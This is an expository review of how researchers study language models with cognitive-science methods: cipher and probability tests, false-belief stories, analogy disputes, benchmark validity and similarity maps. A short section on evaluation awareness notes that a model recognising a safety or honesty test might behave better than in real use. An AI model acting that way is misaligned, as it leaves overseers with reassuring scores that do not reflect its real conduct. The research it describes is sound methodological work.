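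Two results fit the account less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents. And McCoy and colleagues found that Claude 3, another model of the time, decoded some rare shifts well, although its accuracy still peaked at 13. It had apparently learned a more general method, and we can't predict from the training objective alone which models will do so.

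As predicted, rare inputs had little effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have seen in training.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

Post-training changes the objective, so an analysis of next-word prediction may describe only part of what shaped a model. McCoy's group left post-training out of their original analysis because they conjectured that pretraining, being much longer, matters more. But the length of a training stage is a poor guide to its influence. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code, for instance, changed its behaviour well beyond programming.

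*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to solve problems with a chain of thought. It was much better at the rare tasks. For instance, it scored 99.9 per cent on acronyms made from second letters and 100 per cent on those made from first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

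Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1-preview sort words that all began with "i", and they combined a rare cipher with unlikely sentences. In both cases the model did better on the common version of the task.

They also counted the tokens in its chain of thought. OpenAI hid the text from users but reported its length. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, the model tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its scores on the two were nearly equal. But the counts were almost the same for three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks.

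Token counts could be useful for testing later models, which may make too few errors for a comparison of accuracy. But token counts are harder to interpret, because extra tokens may come from sensible checking as well as from a bias towards likely text. A person decoding "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" would probably stop to check the work too, because the result looks like a mistake.

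The researchers concluded that a full analysis has to cover every kind of optimisation that developers applied to a model. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If high scores count as evidence of reasoning training and the remaining errors as evidence of next-word prediction, almost any result will fit the theory. To make a prediction that could prove wrong, its proponents would have to state in advance how much a given amount of post-training should reduce the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers.

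### Comparing answers with the rules of probability

Rational analysis can also start from the formal rules that correct answers must obey. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Ku and colleagues propose calculating P(A) + P(not A) − 1 from a model's answers and checking how far the result is from zero. Researchers can do this without knowing the event's true probability.

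Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied several rules of this kind to GPT-4 and three other models. They asked about 24 pairs of events in 2025, half of them about English weather and half about politics. Each question went to the model separately. One of the rules was

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

A day that is rainy or cold must be either rainy, or cold without rain. GPT-4's answers systematically broke rules of this form. No model was fully coherent, though the larger models in each family deviated less.

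The errors had a pattern that psychologists already knew from people. Rules with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero on average, while rules with more added terms came out above it. A theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains this by a pull towards the middle. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the result with a prior centred on one half. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

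(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold. The judgements would be 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the rule above would give 0.10 instead of zero. In a rule with two added and two subtracted terms, the four constants of 0.1 cancel out.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-word prediction leads models to make a similar inference from a prior. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory in which random noise distorts the imagined cases. Answering 0.5 to every question would also produce the same pattern of deviations, although the models' answers varied.

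Much newer models are more coherent, at least on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short sets of records and asked for probabilities that depend on an unstated fact. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from its track record whether one of them is careful. If X is the closure, the answers should satisfy

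P(X) = P(careful) × P(X | careful) + P(careless) × P(X | careless)

The correct values give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, typically seven to nine points for probabilities near one half, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models did well on the simplest check, which was whether their probabilities for the possible states of the unstated fact added up to 1. The totals were usually within 0.02 of 1.

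Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash takes this difference as a sign that the incoherence comes from each model's own training and not from a shared rule of thumb. If so, next-word prediction alone can't explain the incoherence, because all these models were presumably trained on it. These results don't measure how much models have improved since GPT-4, because Potash tested a different rule and supplied the evidence in the prompt, whereas Zhu and Griffiths asked about open-ended future events.

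Incoherence was also a useful sign of inaccuracy. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62), partly because two conflicting answers can't both be right.

### When content affects logic

In logic, an argument's validity depends only on its form. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Replacing "roses" with "cats" leaves the form unchanged and makes the mistake obvious. People often accept the argument about roses because they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect.

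*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested people and the leading models of the time on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether arguments like the one about roses are valid, and choosing the cards that could show a rule to be false (the Wason selection task). Both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the correct inference.

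Bayes' rule could explain this effect in a model. People mostly write down conclusions they believe, so believable conclusions have a high prior in the training text. If the model is uncertain about the logical form, this prior can sway its answer. But people show the same effect without having been trained to predict internet text, and a model could also have learned it from examples of human reasoning in its training data. A correct prediction from the training task is therefore only weak evidence that the task caused the behaviour, especially when people behave the same way. The difference in performance between cipher shifts of two and three is stronger evidence, since a person who can decode one can presumably decode the other.

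A model can also give a wrong answer because of how it is tested. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which models chose between gambles. With a chain of thought, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value, but without one they sometimes ignored the probabilities. Cognitive scientists would say that a model can perform badly on a test without lacking the competence being tested.

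### A rational analysis of in-context learning

Most of these studies predict the direction of an effect but not its size. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes numerical predictions about small transformers trained for the study. In one of its three tasks, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next one. The training data come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls.

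There are two sensible strategies. A memorising predictor knows the mixture in each training urn and works out which urn the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor ignores the training urns and estimates the mixture from the balls drawn so far.

Suppose one training urn has 90 per cent red balls and the other has 20 per cent. A new urn has equal numbers of red and white balls, and 50 of the first 100 draws are red. The memorising predictor matches these draws to the second training urn and gives red a probability of 20 per cent on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 50 per cent, which is correct. On the training urns, however, memorising almost always gives a lower loss.

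Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained model as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on memorising grows with

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by measuring the compressed size of its code and data. A predictor that stores many urns doesn't compress well. They fitted α, γ and a third number, β, which sets how strongly complexity counts.

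When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the model generalises. If training goes on long enough, the advantage in loss outweighs the penalty and the model switches to memorising. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. Adding urns makes memorising more complex, so the formula predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of urns. The times measured in the experiments did grow faster, although the last two departed from the predicted curve.

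The formula closely matched the models' predictions with only three fitted numbers per setting. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urn task, and the fit was similarly good for the other two tasks. The formula also worked for combinations of training time and number of urns not used for fitting, which is a stronger test than explaining known results. But the researchers chose settings in which two known strategies describe nearly all of the behaviour, and they fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. A large language model may have many more strategies, which nobody has listed.

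The order of learning is the reverse of that in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. Explanations of both refer to a preference for simpler solutions, so that preference alone doesn't determine which strategy comes first. The order also depends on the details of the data and the training.

### Mechanisms and the boundaries between levels

Accurately predicting a model's behaviour doesn't show how the model produces it. McCoy and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim language models calculate a likelihood and a prior. A model that writes "changed" for "chanted" might have decoded every letter correctly and then replaced an unlikely word, or it might have decoded only some of the letters and guessed the rest from context. Both methods favour likely sentences, so researchers would need more revealing errors or a look at the activations to tell them apart.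 Similarly, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted their models' answers without using the weights, so their success can't show where in the network the two strategies are, or whether the network stores them separately.

Another objection, from Angelou's *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (2025), is that the levels are a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and justify that choice. For example, Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation because they are parts of the network, but what they do, "find the earlier occurrence of this token and copy what came next", is an algorithm.

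The levels also affect one another more in a neural network than in a cash register. An engineer can replace a register's gears with transistors and keep the same method of addition. In a neural network, training finds the method by adjusting the numbers that carry it out, so a change to the parts can change the method. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers of their transformers, the models memorised more. To fit them, the researchers had to lower β, the number that sets the complexity penalty. The theory was supposed to follow from the problem and the data, but this number also depends on the network's size.

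Rational analysis has always allowed for limits on computation, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does mean researchers can't finish one level of analysis before starting the next. Ku and colleagues recommend using departures from the ideal solution, such as GPT-4's failure on a shift of two, as clues to the algorithm. Anyone who knew only that the task was to decode a cipher would expect all shifts to be about equally easy. The uneven scores suggest GPT-4 had learned a few particular shifts and had no general procedure for counting back through the alphabet.

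## Behavioural experiments on reasoning and social understanding

GPT-4's uneven cipher scores are a clue to its method, but they can fit more than one explanation. To decide between explanations, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change one thing about a problem, keep everything else the same, and check which explanation predicted the new answers.

Suppose a model solves a famous puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. It may have done the arithmetic, or it may have repeated an answer from its training text. If a researcher changes the prices, a model that does the arithmetic should give a new answer, while one that repeats its training text should give the old one. But if she also makes the puzzle twice as long, a wrong answer could be due to the length, so she learns much less from it.

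### Language models as participants

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should study language models with the kinds of experiments psychologists have refined over decades. Developers mostly rank models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Psychologists design experiments to find out how a participant arrives at an answer, so a mistake can be more useful to them than a correct answer.

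Users encounter a model's behaviour, which researchers can rarely predict from its weights and activations. Behavioural tests work on models of any size, including those whose weights are secret.

A behavioural experiment gives a model a question that it should answer one way if it has a certain ability and another way if it lacks it. The first answer is good evidence of the ability only if nothing else would produce it, so researchers spend much of their effort on controls, which are versions of the test that rule out other causes. The second answer can also mislead, because a model may have the ability and still make mistakes, as people who know how to multiply sometimes do.

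Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that words like "reasoning" may lead readers to assume a model works as a person does, but argue that such terms can be as useful for models as everyday psychology is for people. This is reasonable as long as the terms lead to predictions. For example, saying that a model keeps track of what each character believes is useful if it correctly predicts the model's answers to new stories.

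### Famous puzzles with small changes

In one of the first studies of this kind, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from the psychological literature. One describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People tend to choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. It solved six of the twelve problems, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make.

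These problems are so well known that GPT-3 had probably seen some of them in training. Binz and Schulz therefore changed a few details.

| Original problem | GPT-3's answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the cards A, K, 4 and 7 must you turn over to test the rule that a vowel has an even number on the back? | A and 7 (correct) | List the cards as 4, 7, A and K | A and K (wrong) |
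| In a city where 15% of taxis are blue and 85% green, how likely is it that the taxi in an accident was blue? | About right | Ask how likely it is that the taxi was black | 20% |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents (a common mistake; the answer is 5) | Write that the bat costs $1 more than the bat | 10 cents |

The card problem is the cleanest comparison, because only the order of the cards changed. In both versions GPT-3 chose A and the last card on the list. That may be a coincidence, which a researcher could check by trying all 24 orders.

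Twelve problems with one answer each are a small sample, so Binz and Schulz also used a program to generate more prompts, including over 13,000 choices between two gambles. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models they tested chose better than chance, and it did somewhat worse than people. It showed three of six known human biases, such as preferring a guaranteed gain to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. In a game where people deliberately try the options they know least about, it showed no sign of doing so. It also failed a longer task on cause and effect, although it had solved all three of the short causal problems.

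Hagendorff and colleagues report that such human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models by 2024. The newer models may reason better, or they may have seen the problems and their solutions more often in training. Both explanations predict higher scores, so researchers can't tell them apart using the published problems.

### How much a correct answer proves

New problems are more informative than published ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model would solve a published problem 90 per cent of the time if it had the ability, and also 90 per cent of the time if it had memorised the solution. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a correct answer under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so a correct answer favours neither explanation.

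Now suppose the researcher writes new problems with the same structure but different wording, names and numbers. A model with the ability should still solve 90 per cent of them, but a model that relies on memory might solve only 30 per cent. Each correct answer favours ability by 3 to 1, and four independent correct answers favour it by 81 to 1 (3⁴). A researcher who had thought memorisation nine times as likely as ability should now think ability nine times as likely as memorisation.

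A wrong answer counts for more than a correct one in this example. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7, so one failure after the four successes would reduce the odds of ability from 81 to about 12.

These odds hold only if the problems are independent. If four stories differ only in the characters' names, the same shortcut may solve all of them, so the last three successes add little evidence. A model that draws its tokens at random may answer the same prompt correctly nine times out of ten or only six, and a researcher has to repeat the prompt several times to tell which. But repeating it doesn't show how the model would do on other prompts. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend wording each task in many different ways and varying the order of the answer options.

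The calculation also covers only the explanations the researcher has thought of. If a simple rule of thumb would also solve 90 per cent of the new problems, the researcher can't use them to tell whether the model has the ability or is following the rule. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, use a Bayesian framework to draw inferences from behaviour, whatever kind of system produced it. They argue that researchers' expectations of a model before a test should take into account how it perceives and interacts with the world, which is very different from how a person does.

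### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The standard test is a story about someone with a false belief. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes the version that Wimmer and Perner gave to children in the early 1980s. Maxi's family keeps chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother moves it to a green one. When asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did.

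The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that he compared 11 models with children from earlier studies. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to guard against memorised answers. Half of the tasks were about an object that someone moves, as in Maxi's story, and half were about a closed container with the wrong label, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024).

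Each task in Kosinski's published study consisted of eight stories, some in which a character held a false belief and some in which the character knew the truth. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, so a model guessing between two answers each time would have passed about one task in 256. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds.

An earlier version of the study, from 2023, found that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the first, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

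| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
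| The containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed a second question about the transparent bag, when asked what Sam loves eating. He later found that his prompt contained an extra space, and that removing it changed the most probable answer from "chocolate" to "popcorn".

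Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a program multiplies 100 pairs of small numbers correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261, its score of 99 per cent is misleading, because a general method of multiplication would also work for the larger pair. His altered stories help distinguish between two explanations, because a model that tracks what Sam can see should answer "popcorn", while one that follows the usual script for such stories should answer "chocolate". Kosinski, quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), replies that Ullman picked only two of the 40 tasks.

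A more serious problem appeared when researchers gave altered stories like Ullman's to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, confirmed that GPT models did poorly on them, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Some of the stories are odd. In one, John returns to a room with a transparent box, and the text adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader may take to mean that he hasn't noticed the cat in the box. A model could also fail on this story because it misunderstands the physical situation rather than John's mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone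 who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it.

### The same tests on newer models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without its chain of thought. All of them got full marks on the standard false-belief stories, and only Grok made a mistake on stories about what one character believes another believes. Because Ullman's stories had been public for years, the researchers wrote 14 new questions based on seven of his eight alterations.

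Claude got full marks on all ten questions about five of the alterations when it used a chain of thought, and 7 points out of 10 without one. But every model scored zero on the four questions about transparent containers or objects lying on something rather than in it, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the two about transparent containers. In one of these stories, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where anyone entering the room could see it. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and gave the old location.

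The researchers suggest that people find such stories easy because they picture the scene. Claude's summary fits a simpler explanation, that Claude recognised the familiar plot and gave the familiar answer. We also can't assume people would get these questions right, because de Haan's group tested only models and Strachan's participants failed on half of a similar set.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a more balanced design from Trott and co-authors, who had published 12 stories in 2023 with 16 versions of each, 192 in all. The main character either sees the object being moved or doesn't, and the final sentence begins either "she thinks the book is in the" or "she goes to get the book from the". The order in which the text mentions the two places also varies. The researchers did not find the stories when they searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open model families. They then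 compared the probabilities that 17 models with public weights gave to the two places.

Stories with true beliefs are an essential control because a model that always names the object's first location gets every false-belief story right without tracking anyone's beliefs, but gets every true-belief story wrong. Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones. The wording "thinks" also improved performance when the belief was false and worsened it when the belief was true, while "goes to get" had the opposite effect.

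Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that people tend to write "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they aren't sure Bo did, and "Alex knows" when they are. A model could therefore learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which Kouwenhoven's group cites, studied 41 models and found that such verbs affect people's answers in a similar way, so the effect doesn't show that models can't track beliefs. But because the word alone can raise a model's score on false-belief questions, a high score by itself is poor evidence that the model tracks beliefs.

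Results that de Haan and colleagues took from another study show that an average score can hide large changes in performance. On one set of stories, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 64 per cent with both a short and a long chain of thought. With the short one, it correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 65.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. With the long one, it correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the false-belief questions but only 28.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. More reasoning apparently made the model more likely to assume that a character was mistaken. But another model, o1, got better at true-belief questions with more reasoning.

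### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. People who speak perfect English still make grammatical mistakes when they are tired. A test measures performance, so researchers need further evidence to infer competence.

Strachan's group faced this problem when they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 on five aspects of social understanding. They ran 15 separate chats per test and used new items alongside the published ones. They also compared the models with people on every test, with 1,907 participants in total. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends someone by accident. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible,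 not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story.

GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew or to choose between several possibilities, or it might have inferred the answer but avoided committing to it. To find out, the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. It apparently had the competence, but caution had lowered its performance. Its original answer is also defensible, because the story doesn't strictly establish what Lisa knew.

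The right answer to every question in this test was "she didn't know", so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Llama 2 had scored almost perfectly on the original test, well above people. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that she didn't, or gave no hint. GPT-4's answers followed the hints, as people's did. Llama 2 answered in much the same way whether the remark gave no hint or implied that the speaker knew, so its high score was probably due to a bias towards assuming ignorance.

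Giving people more preparation than models can also hide the models' competence. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen re-examined an earlier finding that people were better than language models at sentences with clauses inside other clauses. The people had received training before the test, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with examples, it did better than the people had. The earlier comparison had therefore measured the effect of practice as well as grammatical ability.

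Other tests require skills unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied this problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). For instance, a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Only the first method requires the model to understand an instruction and talk about language. Models did worse on the more demanding versions of several tasks, and the gap was largest for small models. Scores from the more demanding versions can therefore exaggerate how much an ability improves with model size.

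Side demands also make a failure weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with the ability succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a model that relies on memory succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is then 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. If a complicated answer format lowers the first model's success rate to 40 per cent and leaves the second's unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, and a wrong answer is almost no evidence against the ability.

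Help in the prompt raises the opposite worry, that the researcher may supply part of the ability. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two games instead of stories to test 251 people and collect 2,099 model runs. In one game, the player is an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would react to its moves.

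With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 had an average payoff of 18.5, well below that of people. When the researchers asked it to first predict the employer's move, its payoff rose to 27.8, about the same as people's. Without this help, GPT-5 did about as well as people. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

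The prediction step may have brought out an ability that GPT-4.1 already had but didn't use. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with this step, from 14.2 to 22.4, but better prediction can't explain that gain because its predictions were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to have higher payoffs, so the step may have helped partly by making Gemini's play less repetitive. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices, because they couldn't identify a player's strategy from payoffs alone.

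### Letter-string analogies

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is failing because of a side demand of the task. If a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the one after it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and university students many such problems, some with more complicated rules. GPT-3 did better than the students overall.

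Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) shuffled some letters of the alphabet or replaced them with symbols, because the ordinary alphabet is very common in training text. They included the new order in the prompt. For example, if the alphabet begins g r k b t m and g r k changes to g r b, then k b t should change to k b m. The rule is still "replace the last letter with the next one", but knowing the normal alphabet no longer helps. People did about as well as before, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have.

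Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems require a model to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run programs, which could do the counting, and it solved the problems about as well as people.

This is good evidence that counting was a large part of the difficulty. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so the models weren't simply unable to read the list. People who accept all of the scores could still disagree about what they mean, because whether counting is a side demand depends on how they define the ability. It is a side demand if the ability is finding the rule, but applying the rule is part of the task if the ability is carrying out an analogy with unfamiliar material on one's own.

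### What benchmarks measure

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. The altered alphabets would have low construct validity as a test of analogy if they mainly measured counting.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in published benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

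| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete tasks from the real world | Under 10% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8 per cent defined something whose meaning experts dispute, such as harmlessness. At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks included questions chosen because they were readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate this risk with AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

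The lack of statistics matters because small differences between models often mean little. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on a test of 200 questions and another scores 83. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) is about four points, so the second model may not be any better than the first.

The review's counts are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review is stronger evidence that weak validation is common than that any single percentage is accurate.

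### When a model recognises a test

People in psychology experiments often try to guess what the researcher wants to find, and some change their behaviour accordingly. Psychologists therefore hide the purpose of a study or give participants a cover story. In Sohail's games, for example, the researchers told people they were playing against a real person, but their opponent was a program.

A language model can also behave differently when its prompt looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and co-authors measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test a higher probability than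 the real example in 83 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

This shows that models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. It doesn't show how often they do so unprompted, or whether it changes their answers. In the 2026 experiments of de Haan and colleagues, several models wrote in their reasoning, without being asked, that a story was a standard false-belief test, but the researchers didn't report how often this happened. In the story about the flower, that remark came just before the wrong answer.

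A model that recognises a reasoning test may apply a familiar solution to a problem that only looks familiar. In a test of honesty or safety, it might behave better than it would in real use, which would make its score too reassuring. A researcher can make the test more realistic or compare two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the model's answers differ between versions, the appearance of a test affects them. Otherwise, the model may have treated both versions as tests, or neither.

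### Same answer, different process

Kosinski argues that psychologists must either accept that models which pass false-belief tests have a theory of mind, or admit that the tests don't measure it in children either. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that when we judge whether another mind understands something, we also consider what kind of process probably produced its answers, so a test can be valid for children and still leave doubts about a machine.

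Strachan and colleagues give a reason why the same test may measure different things in children and language models. A child who knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard has to set this knowledge aside to say where Maxi will look. A language model may have no point of view of its own to set aside, in which case the story lacks the difficulty that made it a useful test for children.

More experiments can narrow down the possible explanations only if those explanations predict different answers. One model might keep a record of what each character has seen, while another combines thousands of learned patterns about words like "leaves", "moves" and "thinks". If the two methods produce the same answers for every story anyone can write, no behavioural experiment will show which one a model uses.

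## Inferring internal representations from behaviour

Some psychology experiments have no correct answers. For example, a person might rate how similar pairs of colours are, such as red and orange. From enough ratings, a researcher can work out how that person organises colours. Psychologists have several ways of inferring hidden structure from patterns in people's responses. Most of them also work on language models and need only the models' answers.

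### Maps from similarity ratings

Multidimensional scaling turns ratings into a map. Researchers ask how similar each pair of items is, put the ratings in a table called a similarity matrix, and convert them into dissimilarities. A program then places one point for each item and moves the points until their distances match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. One version minimises

Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

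where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between items i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points, and the sum runs over all pairs.

Suppose someone rates the dissimilarity of pairs of colours, giving 1 for red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, but 1.4 for red and green and for yellow and blue. On a flat surface, the four colours fit at the corners of a square, whose diagonals are about 1.4 times as long as its sides. They don't fit on a line, where rainbow order would put red and blue 3 apart instead of 1. With more colours, the points form a circle, the familiar colour wheel, even though the person only compared pairs.

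Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, collected similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts identified colours by hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red. The models rated each pair between 0 and 1, after being shown three other pairs with human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and compared the averages with people's ratings. The highest correlation reported for each modality ranged from 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments to 0.92 for pitch. It was only 0.57 for consonants, but people didn't agree much about consonants either, since the average ratings from two halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.46.

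GPT-4's colour ratings produced a colour wheel. For pitch, the researchers used 25 tones covering two octaves. The models rated tones as less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again at exactly one octave, as it does for people. In three dimensions, GPT-3's ratings formed a helix with one turn per octave, so that each note lay above the same note an octave lower. The researchers had first averaged the ratings of all pairs the same distance apart, which probably made the helix more regular.

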